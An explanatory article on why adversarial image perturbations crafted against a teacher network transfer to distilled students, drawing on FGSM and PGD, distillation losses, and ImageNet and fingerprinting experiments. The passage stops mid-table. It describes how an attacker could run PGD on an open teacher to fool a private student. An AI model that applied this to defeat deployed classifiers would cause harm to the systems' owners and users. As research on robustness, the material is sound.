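# Why adversarial examples transfer from teacher to student in knowledge distillation, and what shared architecture and pretraining add

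## Adversarial examples, distillation and transfer

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and accurate, and the student is small enough to run on a phone or in a car. An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong output. In experiments, an image altered to fool the teacher often fools the student too, even though the attacker didn't use the student to compute the alteration. The student may acquire this weakness by imitating the teacher, but the two networks often have similar designs and have learned from the same images, so they might have shared it anyway.

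### How an attack works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a label they had chosen. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the changes were too small to notice, and it labelled every photograph in a small random sample of the altered images "ostrich".

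Later work mostly turns the problem round: fix how large the change may be, then look for the most damaging change of that size. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

where $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\delta$ the perturbation, which must stay inside the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. Training holds the images still and adjusts the weights to push the loss down; an attack holds the weights still and adjusts the image to push it up.

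The attacker's main tool is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$. It has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases, and the algorithm that computes gradients for training supplies it cheaply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed keeping only the sign of each entry and taking one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

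Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

To explain why such a small step can work, Goodfellow and his co-authors started with a single linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. Moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's output by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though the change to each input stays the same. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so moving each by one brightness level out of 255 can shift the unit's output by about 590 times its average weight. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because its effects on the output mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the step to work. They changed the class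 predicted by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image.

One step trusts the gradient at the starting image for the whole distance. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many shorter steps and computes the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

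Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the allowed range back to the nearest edge of that range after each step. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi et al., 2026) uses a typical current setting, generating training attacks with ten steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255. A pixel that keeps moving in the same direction from its original value reaches the limit after four steps, and the remaining six steps correct pixels whose best direction has changed.

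PGD became the standard attack partly because of an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They ran PGD on five images, starting from 100,000 random points within the allowed range for each, and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss may exist.

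The limit on the change is the perturbation budget, and the literature states it in two ways. One is a maximum change per pixel value (the max norm, written $\ell_\infty$), as in the 8/255 above. The other is an average over the whole image, usually as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{RMS}}, \qquad \text{RMS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

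so a higher PSNR means a smaller perturbation. Moving every value by 8/255 gives about 30 dB. The average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues reported for AlexNet, 0.0065 in RMS terms, comes to about 44 dB. The two kinds of budget do not convert cleanly, because an average says nothing about where the change sits. An attacker who alters one value in a hundred by 80/255 also lands at 30 dB, with ten times the maximum change.

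### Three ways to distil

The standard form of distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, the logits $z_j$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\sigma_j(z/\tau) = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. Suppose the logits for three classes are 10, 5 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, and a student trained on them would learn little beyond the winning class. At temperature 5 they become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which makes the ranking of the wrong answers clear. Hinton and his co-authors wanted to pass that ranking on to the student. In their example, a good classifier may rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it still makes that mistake far more often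 than it mistakes the BMW for a carrot.

The student learns to match these softened probabilities. With $z_t$ for the teacher's logits and $z_s$ for the student's, the loss in the form that Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, use is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = -\tau^2 \sum_j \sigma_j(z_t/\tau)\, \log \sigma_j(z_s/\tau)$$

The loss is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It differs from that divergence only by a term that the student cannot affect. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for high temperatures, which shrink the gradients by the same factor. Developers normally add the ordinary classification loss on the true labels and weight the two parts. Hinton and colleagues also showed that at high temperature, with the logits centred on zero, minimising the distillation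 loss is equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits. The student then has to reproduce all of the teacher's logits, including those for classes that neither network would ever pick.

Matching features goes deeper into the network. Most vision models have a large backbone that turns an image into features (lists of numbers describing its content) and a small head that turns those features into the output the task requires, such as class probabilities or a label or distance for every pixel. The same backbone can support many heads. In 2013, for example, Szegedy's group trained a car detector on the final features of a network with about a billion parameters, without changing that network, and found adversarial examples for the combined model.

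Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, made the student match the teacher's features at a chosen intermediate layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert f_t - r(f_s) \big\rVert^2$$

where $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the teacher's and the student's features for the same image. The small extra module $r$ learns along with the student and bridges the difference in width, since the student's layer usually holds fewer numbers. The two layers need not sit at the same depth. In one of their experiments the eleventh layer of a thin student matched the second layer of its teacher, and the student ended up slightly more accurate than the teacher (91.6% against 90.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes) with under a third of the parameters.

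The contrastive approach asks for less than an exact match on each image and adds a condition across images. Tian, Krishnan and Isola (2019), in *Contrastive Representation Distillation*, argued that matching output probabilities loses structure in the teacher's representation. Their method pulls the student's features $s(x)$ towards the teacher's features $t(x)$ for the same image and pushes them away from the teacher's features for other images $y_1, \dots, y_N$:

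$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRD}} = -\log h\big(s(x), t(x)\big) - \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\Big(1 - h\big(s(x), t(y_j)\big)\Big)$$

$$h(a,b) = \frac{e^{a\cdot b/\tau}}{e^{a\cdot b/\tau} + N/M}$$

$M$ is the number of training images, $\tau$ is again a scaling constant, and $h$ approaches 1 when two feature vectors point the same way. Versions differ in how they choose the other images. Ojha and colleagues describe them as coming from other classes. Random draws from the training data can include images of the same class, which the loss then pushes apart. *Multi-level Knowledge Distillation via Knowledge Alignment and Correlation* (2020) criticises the original method for the bias that random sampling introduces. The original method keeps a large store of old features to compare against, whereas *Discriminative and Consistent Representation Distillation* (2024) uses the current batch of images.

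In all three methods, the student learns from the teacher's response to each training image, given as output probabilities or internal features. The student receives neither the teacher's weights nor the input gradients that an attacker needs. The developer may have the whole teacher, but matching features requires only reading its inner layers, and matching outputs requires only submitting images and recording the outputs.

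However, a student can learn a good deal from a teacher's responses. Hinton's group trained a student on handwritten digits after removing every 3 from its training images. After they raised its bias towards 3 by an amount tuned on the test set, the student correctly classified 98.6% of the 3s in that set. It could only have learned the shape of a 3 from the teacher's responses to other digits.

### Transfer, and what two networks may share

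An adversarial example transfers when a perturbation computed on one model, the source, also degrades the output of another, the target. The attacker needs the source's gradients, but needs no access to the target beyond the ability to submit the image.

Adversarial examples have been known to transfer between separately trained networks since they were first studied. Szegedy's group split the MNIST digits into two halves and trained three small networks, two with different architectures on one half and a third on the other half. They built adversarial examples on one network, scaled the perturbations up to an RMS size of 0.1, and tested the examples on the other two. The network with a different architecture but the same training images misclassified 98% of them, compared with 43% for the network with the same architecture but different training images. Random noise of the same size caused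 under 3% errors. The networks were tiny, there was only one of each kind, and at the original, smaller perturbation size the two figures were only 26% and 6%. Still, much of the effect transferred without any distillation.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that, to a first approximation, a perturbation raises the target's loss whenever it has a positive dot product with the target's input gradient, so the two models' gradients need only roughly align for an example to transfer. They also trained twelve networks to classify digits, varying only the random seed. Examples built against the full ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%, while examples built against a single member gave it an error rate of 87.9%. The perturbations were large ($\varepsilon = 0.25$), but these networks, which had the same architecture and training data, clearly shared most of their weakness.

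This is what makes the distilled student hard to interpret. A teacher and its student may have four things in common, and each could make the teacher's adversarial examples work on the student:

- imitated outputs or features, which is distillation proper;
- architecture, the type and arrangement of layers, as when both are convolutional networks (which slide small filters across the image) or both are transformers (which relate patches of the image to one another);
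- pretraining, the long first phase of learning on a large general dataset before training for a particular task;
- training data, the images and labels of the task itself.

Two models can share pretraining in three ways. They may contain the same pretrained weights, as when two heads use one frozen backbone. They may start from the same weights and diverge in later training, like the specialist classifiers in Hinton's paper, which each began as a copy of one general model. Or they may share only the pretraining data and objective. The effect on transfer probably decreases in that order, though this is a guess until someone measures it. To isolate the effect of imitation, researchers usually compare the distilled student with an independent student that has the same architecture and data but no teacher.

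Transfer matters in practice because a company may deploy a student distilled from a publicly available teacher. In 2015, Hinton and his co-authors justified distillation commercially by noting that a model serving many people faces stricter limits on speed and cost than a laboratory model. Since then, the teachers have increasingly been foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) calls them a rich source of knowledge for distillation and gives as an example CLIP, an openly released model that relates images to text. A company that distils an openly released model may keep the student secret, but an attacker can still download the teacher, run PGD on it, and submit the resulting adversarial examples to the student.

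Early results suggested that distillation made networks less sensitive to gradient-based attacks, but Carlini and Wagner then designed stronger attacks that it did not stop, as Takahashi and colleagues recount. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) still describes deep networks as vulnerable to small perturbations that reliably cause misclassification. Takahashi and colleagues trained one student on attacked images, using a teacher that had itself been trained to resist attacks. The student classified 84% of clean images correctly, and 52% under the most damaging of four attacks. Most distilled models in use have had no such training, so if the teacher's adversarial examples also fool the student, keeping the student's weights private protects it less than its owner might expect.

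## Does distillation itself make the student easier to fool?

The early digit experiments showed that separately trained networks share many weaknesses, so if half of the images an attacker makes by running PGD on a teacher also fool its student, that alone doesn't show that distillation is the cause. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pointed out that examples built on a neural network can fool even a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. They also trained two networks, each on half of the MNIST images, and used distillation for the second. Examples that the first network misclassified with high confidence also fooled the second, although the first had not been its teacher.

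### Two controls

To find the effect of distillation, researchers need a difference between two students. Let $A_T$ be the set of adversarial images that fool the teacher $T$, and let $F(M, A)$ be the fooling rate of model $M$ on a set $A$, the share of those images that change its prediction. The inherited vulnerability is then

$$V_T = F(S_{\text{dist}}, A_T) - F(S_{\text{ind}}, A_T)$$

where $S_{\text{dist}}$ is the distilled student and $S_{\text{ind}}$ the independent one. Weaknesses that come from the architecture or the data should raise both rates, so subtracting one from the other removes most of their effect.

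A positive difference could still mean either that the distilled student picked up weaknesses particular to its teacher, or that distillation made it more fragile in general, so that adversarial images from any source fool it more often. Testing both students on adversarial images made on a third network, which taught neither of them, can distinguish these explanations. If the distilled student is more fragile in general, it should do worse than the independent student on these images too. If it does worse only on images made on its teacher, the extra weakness came from the teacher.

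### The ImageNet experiment

Ojha and colleagues used both controls in 2022 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took already trained teachers from a public library and trained students by output matching, feature matching and the contrastive loss. For each method, they trained two students that differed only in the random seed. They also trained two independent students for comparison.

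They then attacked each teacher on 5,000 random test images, using five gradient-sign steps. Between 85% and 87% of the altered images changed the teacher's prediction. They tested the students only on these successful images, so a student's fooling rate here is the share of them that also fooled the student.

Three of the four teacher-student pairs consisted of convolutional networks. One paired ResNet50 with ResNet18, a shallower version of the same design. Another paired VGG19 with VGG11, a shallower version of an older design, and the third combined a ResNet with a VGG network. In the fourth pair, the teacher was a vision transformer (ViT) and the student was a ResNet18. The table gives the average fooling rates in per cent.

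| Teacher → student | Independent | Output matching | Feature matching | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → ResNet18 | 44.2 | 52.0 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| VGG19 → VGG11 | 62.3 | 69.7 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| VGG19 → ResNet18 | 36.2 | 43.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| ViT → ResNet18 | 21.9 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| VGG19 → VGG11, attacked with images made on a foreign ResNet18 | 69.0 | 70.5 | 70.7 | 70.6 |

For ResNet50 and ResNet18, distillation adds 4 to 8 percentage points to a transfer rate of 44%. About 4,240 of the 5,000 adversarial images fooled the teacher. Of those, about 1,870 also changed the independent student's prediction, and between 2,050 and 2,200 changed the distilled students' predictions. An attacker using one ResNet's adversarial images against another would therefore have had most of this success without distillation.

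The gains are larger when VGG19 is the teacher, at 7 to 17 points for VGG11 and 7 to 13 for ResNet18. The independent student's rate is still between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the distilled student's in all three convolutional pairs. No distillation loss consistently adds the most, since feature matching adds the least in the ResNet pair and by far the most in the VGG pair.

Ojha and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with three more pairs of convolutional networks. Distillation raised the fooling rate by 7 to 31 percentage points, so its effect is not always modest. The largest increase came when ShuffleNet, a compact network for phones, was trained to match the features of a wide ResNet, and its fooling rate doubled from 31.2% to 62.6%. Across all six convolutional pairs and three distillation losses, the distilled students were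 fooled more often in each of the 18 comparisons.

### The transformer teacher and the foreign attack

Distillation from the ViT teacher barely changed the students' fooling rates. The changes range from a drop of 0.4 points to a rise of 1.5, and although the rises exceed the reported spread between runs, they are much smaller than those in the other pairs. The students did learn something from the ViT, since their accuracy on clean images rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points, about as much as the 0.2 to 0.6 points that ResNet18 gained from VGG19. A low weight on the output-matching loss doesn't explain the small changes either, because the weight was 0.2 with the ViT and only 0.1 with VGG19, where the fooling rate still rose by 7 points. Ojha and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in architecture, which is plausible, though they tested only one transformer teacher and no transformer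 student in this experiment.

In the same rows of the table, the fooling rate also varies widely with the source of the images. For the independent ResNet18, which has no teacher, the rate is 44% on ResNet50's images, 36% on VGG19's and 22% on the ViT's. That 22-point spread is larger than the effect of distillation in any of the ImageNet pairs.

The results for the foreign attack, in the last row, support the view that the extra weakness comes from the teacher. On images made on a ResNet18 that taught none of the students, the distilled VGG11s did only about 1.5 points worse than the independent ones. That difference is hard to distinguish from zero, given two runs per method and reported errors of 0.5 to 0.9 points. Subtracting it from the gap on images made on VGG19 leaves roughly 6 points for output matching, 16 for feature matching and 7 for the contrastive loss.

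The foreign images were strong enough to reveal a difference, since they fooled the independent VGG11 more often than VGG19's own images did (69% against 62%). For the students trained by output matching or the contrastive loss, the foreign ResNet18 was about as good a source of adversarial images as the teacher. Only the feature-matched student was fooled clearly more often by its own teacher's images (80% against 71%). The comparison is loose because the two sets of images are not the same, but inheriting a weakness from the teacher evidently does not make the teacher the best network to attack from. This weakens the idea that an attacker gains by finding out which teacher a company used.

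Ojha and colleagues ran the foreign attack only on the VGG pair, so their experiment doesn't rule out that some of the 4 to 8 point gain for ResNet50 and ResNet18 comes from general fragility.

### How firm are these numbers?

Each pair has one teacher and two students per method, so the reported errors include random variation from training the student but not from training the teacher. The student variation alone can be large. For output matching in the ResNet pair, the 52.0% result has an error of 2.4 points, compared with a gain of 7.8 points.

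The comparison also used only one kind of attack, with five steps, and the written description omits the perturbation budget. This matters because the budget can affect how much distilled and independent networks differ, as an experiment described below showed. The comparison didn't include random noise of the same size, so some of the independent student's 44% may reflect images that were already close to a change of label.

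Ojha and colleagues chose settings meant to make the distilled students more accurate than the independent ones, and in the convolutional ImageNet pairs the distilled students were 0.2 to 0.9 points more accurate. To check whether this mattered, the researchers picked out distilled ResNet18s that had gained essentially no accuracy, scoring between 69.2% and 70.1% against 70.0% for the independent student. Adversarial images made with ResNet50 still fooled these students more often than they fooled the independent one, so higher accuracy doesn't explain why the distilled students were easier to fool. The check doesn't rule out an effect of longer training, since the distilled students trained for 100 passes through the data and the independent ones for 90.

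A subtler problem is that any change of predicted class counts as being fooled, even if the student's mistake differs from the teacher's. If the teacher classifies an altered image of a cat as a dog and the student classifies it as a fox, the image still counts. Ojha and colleagues conclude that the student inherits "the particular way that a teacher is fooled", but to show that, they would also have had to compare the two models' wrong answers.

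Finally, these were all ordinary networks without training against attacks, so the results may not carry over to robust ones.

### Evidence from the hunt for stolen models

Researchers developing ways to detect copied models have made a similar comparison. A company that sells access to a model may suspect that a rival has distilled it. To check, the company can submit adversarial images to the rival's model and see whether it makes the same mistakes as the original. Those mistakes identify a copy only if independently trained models don't also make them, so the researchers have to test both distilled and independently trained models.

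Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, trained copies of a small ResNet on the labels it gave to CIFAR-10 images, and independent networks on the true labels. They then optimised adversarial images to fool 18 copies but not 18 independent networks, and tested the images on five new networks of each kind. An image counted as a success only if the network gave the same wrong label as the original, a stricter test that the ImageNet experiment did not apply. With small perturbations ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the images succeeded on 85% of attempts with copies and 42% with independent networks. With larger perturbations ($\varepsilon = 0.15$), the rates rose to 98% and 75%, and the gap narrowed from 43 points to 23.

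The choice of images matters even more than the budget. When Lukas and colleagues used an earlier method that places images close to the original model's decision boundary (where its answer switches from one class to another), the success rates were 17.6% for copies and 16.3% for independent networks, so this method showed almost no inheritance. Copies do acquire mistakes that independent networks mostly lack, but finding the images that expose them may take a deliberate search. An ordinary attack, such as the one on ImageNet, doesn't involve such a search, and its gains fall in between.

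Two further results in the same work suggest that imitation is the cause. The images worked on the copy less often as Lukas and colleagues replaced more of the original model's labels with true ones. Training the copy on attacked images had a stronger effect, cutting the success rate to 15% at $\varepsilon = 0.025$.

In a more recent test with many more independent networks, *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 distilled copies of each protected model with 120 networks trained from scratch. Each network was scored by how well its answers matched the protected model's on a set of adversarial images. The probability that a randomly chosen distilled copy of a ResNet18 scored higher than a randomly chosen independent network was 0.927 on CIFAR-100 and 0.853 on Fashion-MNIST (a set of small pictures of clothing), compared with 0.5 by chance.

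These figures show a larger effect than random adversarial images would, because Geng and colleagues kept the images that best separated copies from independent networks in a preliminary set of models. That selection is sensible for a fingerprint, but it means the figures are not average rates of inheritance. Some of the separation may also come from differences in design, since the 120 independent networks span six architectures and only 20 are ResNet18s. Still, the result is hard to explain if distillation passes on none of the teacher's particular mistakes.

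### Does the student resemble its teacher at all?

The most serious challenge comes from work that questions how much the student learns from the teacher. For *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained more than 4,000 networks and compared distilled students with two controls. The first was a student trained independently, and the second was a student distilled from a dummy teacher that gave every class the same probability. The second control separates the teacher's specific influence from the general benefit of softer targets.

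With a ResNet50 teacher and ResNet18 students on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the distilled students predicted a different class from the teacher on 49.7% of test images, compared with 49.8% for the independent students. The students with the dummy teacher were the most accurate. Distillation had a clearer effect on the full ImageNet, where disagreement fell from 26.4% to 23.5% when the teacher's outputs had most of the weight in training. The added agreement was disproportionately on images that the teacher classified wrongly.

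The effect also depended on the teacher. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested three ResNet18 teachers on photographs of house numbers, differing only in their random seed. Distillation made students clearly more like the teacher that fitted its training data least closely, but only slightly more like the one that fitted it best. This is a reason to be wary of the exact gains in the ImageNet experiment, which used only one teacher per pair.

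None of these tests used perturbed images, so they neither replicate nor refute the adversarial results. In the closest one, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a small language model on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha", then distilled it into students whose own training text was normal. On a fixed set of prompts, the teacher wrote "tha" 454 times and independent students wrote it 106 times on average. Distilled students wrote it 106 times when the teacher's outputs had a weight of 0.1, 199 times at 0.5 and 436 times at 0.9. The experiment shows that a student can copy a specific mistake, and that it copies the mistake more often as the weight on the teacher's outputs rises, though a planted spelling error is a far simpler flaw than the ones adversarial images exploit.

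The low agreement on ordinary images is also compatible with inherited vulnerability, since the networks that Ojha and colleagues trained show both. On clean ImageNet photographs, the independent ResNet18 already agreed with VGG19 on 75.6% of predictions, and distillation raised this by only 1 to 3 points. On VGG19's adversarial images, distillation raised the same students' fooling rates by 7 to 13 points. Agreement and fooling are different measures, so these increases aren't directly comparable, but a student can evidently inherit much of its teacher's weakness while its predictions on ordinary images hardly change.

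## How copying outputs can copy weaknesses

Distillation gives the student the teacher's outputs on a set of images. An adversarial example exploits something else, namely how the teacher's output changes when an attacker moves an image in a carefully chosen direction. An explanation of inherited vulnerability has to get from the outputs to those changes. Ojha and colleagues offer a geometric argument, which has four steps:

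1. The student matches the teacher's outputs on the training images.
2. Those outputs show how far each image lies from the teacher's decision boundary.
3. A student that reproduces these distances ends up with a similar boundary.
4. A perturbation that carries an image across the teacher's boundary then tends to carry it across the student's.

They illustrate this with red and blue points in a plane. The teacher learns from all the points and draws a line between the colours, while the students see only a few points. Many lines separate those few points by colour, and an independent student may learn any of them. The distilled student also has the teacher's probability for each point, which indicates how far the point is from the teacher's line. If we draw a circle of that radius around each point, the student's line has to just touch every circle, and with enough points only the teacher's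 line does.

All four steps can hold exactly when the classifiers are linear. For deep networks, each of them is open to an objection.

### How closely students match their teachers

The main evidence against the first step comes from Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They began with a case where imitation succeeds. The teacher was LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, trained on only 200 handwritten digits, and the student had the same architecture. With enough extra images labelled by the teacher, the student gave the teacher's answer on over 99% of test images.

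Larger networks on harder images matched their teachers much less closely. A ResNet-56 distilled into an identical ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 agreed with its teacher on under 80% of test images, even after Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to the training set. When the teacher was an ensemble of five ResNet-56s, agreement was 84.5% with flipped and cropped training images and 86% with the best other augmentation method. Students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much as its own students did.

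A student often fails to match its teacher even on the images it trains on. When Stanton and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 to imitate another ResNet-20, the two agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000. Lack of capacity can't be the reason, since the student could match the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. It reached nearly 100% agreement when the teacher's share was 37.5%, but settled on a different and worse solution when the share was 25% or less. They conclude that a good match exists but that ordinary training doesn't find it.

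*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that students never agreed with their teachers 100% of the time, though students that agreed more gained more accuracy from distillation.

Mason-Williams and colleagues use the loss to explain why students copy less from a teacher that fits its training data closely. Let $\alpha$ be the weight on the teacher's outputs and $1-\alpha$ the weight on the true labels. At temperature 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logit for class $k$ is

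$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^{s}_k} = (1-\alpha)\,(p^{s}_k - y_k) + \alpha\,(p^{s}_k - p^{t}_k)$$

where $p^s_k$ and $p^t_k$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that class, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For a wrong class the expression shrinks to $p^s_k - \alpha p^t_k$, so training pushes the student's probability towards $\alpha p^t_k$. If the teacher gives a photograph of a cat a 10% chance of being a dog and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the student's target for "dog" is 9%. But if the teacher is certain of the correct label on every training image, its outputs are the labels, and distillation becomes ordinary training.

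Experiments by Mason-Williams and colleagues fit this. They distilled ResNet50s into identical ResNet50s on TinyImageNet, and compared the distilled students with independent ones that started from the same weights and saw the data in a different order. One teacher had nearly memorised its training images, classifying 99.98% of them correctly. Its distilled students disagreed with it on 15.1% of test images, against 15.3% for the independent students. Another teacher was trained on more heavily altered images, which lowered its training accuracy to 84%. Its distilled students disagreed with it on 13.6% of test images, against 19.6% for the independent students. If adversarial weaknesses follow the same pattern, students should inherit less from teachers that have memorised their data. That remains untested, because what the researchers call adversarial transfer is the misspelling experiment,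 which involved no perturbed inputs.

Agreement on the top answer may also be the wrong measure. When Mason-Williams and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 2 on ImageNet, with $\alpha$ at 0.9, the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the gap between two distributions, fell from 0.106 to 0.081. Yet disagreement on the top answer rose from 23.5% to 26.4%, the level of the independent students. The boundary argument concerns the whole output, so poor agreement on labels is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

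The argument also holds for an imperfect match, as long as the distilled student resembles the teacher more than the independent student does in the respects that matter to an attack.

### What outputs reveal about the boundary

In a linear classifier with two classes, weights $w$ and bias $b$, the score of an image is $z = w \cdot x + b$, and the boundary lies where the score is zero. The probability $p$ of the positive class gives the score exactly, since $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The distance from the image to the boundary is

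$$d = \frac{|z|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A linear classifier's score gives an image's distance from the decision boundary only if the size of the weights, $\lVert w \rVert$, is also known. Two classifiers can both give an image a score of 3, but the boundary is closer in the one whose score changes more steeply. In a deep network, the size of the input gradient plays the role of $\lVert w \rVert$, and it varies from image to image. Distillation gives the student the teacher's score but not this gradient.

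Ojha and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, enough of the teacher's scores determine its decision boundary. True labels only require each training point to fall on the correct side, and many choices of weights do that. Matching the teacher's scores gives one equation for each training point, $w_s \cdot x_i + b_s = z_i$. With $m$ input features there are $m+1$ unknowns, so $m+1$ independent equations have a single solution. The teacher's weights and bias solve these equations, so a student that matches the scores must have the same weights and bias.

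The proof requires the equations to be independent. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and a linear classifier for them has only 785 unknowns per score, so there are more than enough equations. But the corner pixels are black in every image. If black is stored as 0, the weights on those pixels drop out of every equation, and the student can match the teacher's scores exactly on the training images with any values there. An attacker can brighten the corners, and the two models can then give different scores. Photographs vary at least slightly in every direction, but in many directions they vary so little that the equations hardly constrain the weights.

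Deep networks add a further problem. Their outputs can bend between the training images, so a student can match the teacher's values at every training image without matching its slopes, which are what an attack follows. Suppose a teacher with one input computes $f(x) = x$, and the training points are the whole numbers. A student that computes $x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin(2\pi x)$ matches the teacher at every one of them. But the student's slope at those points is about −2.1, while the teacher's is 1, so a small step that raises the teacher's output lowers the student's. Real networks are usually smoother than this, but the distillation loss itself does not rule it out.

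### Gradient alignment and gradient size

How much the slopes matter can be worked out to a first approximation. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, did so for any pair of source and target models. Take the teacher as the source and the student as the target, and write $g_T$ and $g_S$ for the input gradients of their losses at an image $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the student's loss is roughly

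$$L_S(x+\delta) \approx L_S(x) + \delta \cdot g_S$$

The attacker knows only the teacher. If the budget limits the perturbation's overall length (its L2 norm) to $\varepsilon$, the best choice against the teacher is a step of that length along its gradient, $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_T / \lVert g_T \rVert$. Substituting this gives the increase in the student's loss:

$$\Delta L_S \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{g_T \cdot g_S}{\lVert g_T \rVert} = \varepsilon\, \lVert g_S \rVert \cos\theta$$

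where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the student's gradient, $\lVert g_S \rVert$, sets how much damage any attack of this length could do. An attacker who had the student's weights would achieve $\varepsilon \lVert g_S \rVert$. The gradient alignment, $\cos\theta$, is the share of that damage which the teacher's perturbation achieves. If it is negative, the attack improves the student's answer.

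With a limit per pixel, as in the sign attacks on ImageNet, the corresponding formula is

$$\Delta L_S \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \operatorname{sgn}(g_{T,i})\, g_{S,i}$$

Pixel values where the two gradients have the same sign add to the damage, and those where the signs differ subtract from it.

Even low alignment can let an attack transfer. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in absolute value, so an alignment of only 0.1 would make the teacher's perturbation nearly 40 times as effective as random noise of the same length. Attacks on undefended networks are often much stronger than they need to be, so a tenth of the maximum effect may be enough to change the student's answer.

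In this formula, a student that is more fragile in general would have a larger gradient, while a student that took on its teacher's weaknesses would have a gradient better aligned with the teacher's. Adversarial images made on the unrelated ResNet18 fooled distilled and independently trained VGG11s at nearly the same rate, which suggests that distillation mainly improved alignment in that teacher-student pair.

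Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images, using several kinds of classifier, including neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. When the source and target had better-aligned gradients, their perturbations were more similar, and attacks made on the source came closer to doing as much damage to the target as direct attacks did. Within each kind of classifier, the version with stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps the model simple) had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. A second experiment, on detecting malicious Android apps, gave largely the same results.

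The experiments used small two-class models and no distillation, so they support the formula but not the claim that imitation aligns gradients. The formula is also incomplete, since attacks on the digits transferred to random forests, which have no gradients. In a deep network, the gradient changes during the attack, so alignment at the original image is only a rough guide to what happens after ten PGD steps.

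### A linear example

In a hypothetical example, a linear teacher gives each input the score $3x_1 + 4x_2$. A linear student learns to match these scores by gradient descent, using only training points with $x_2 = 0$. Each update to the student's weights is a multiple of a training point, so its second weight never changes.

The attacker moves a point by $\varepsilon$ in the direction (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the teacher's score by $5\varepsilon$. The table shows the effect of the same move on three students that differ only in their starting weights.

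| Start | End | Gradient size | Gradient alignment | Change in score under the attack | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | −1.8ε | 1.0 |
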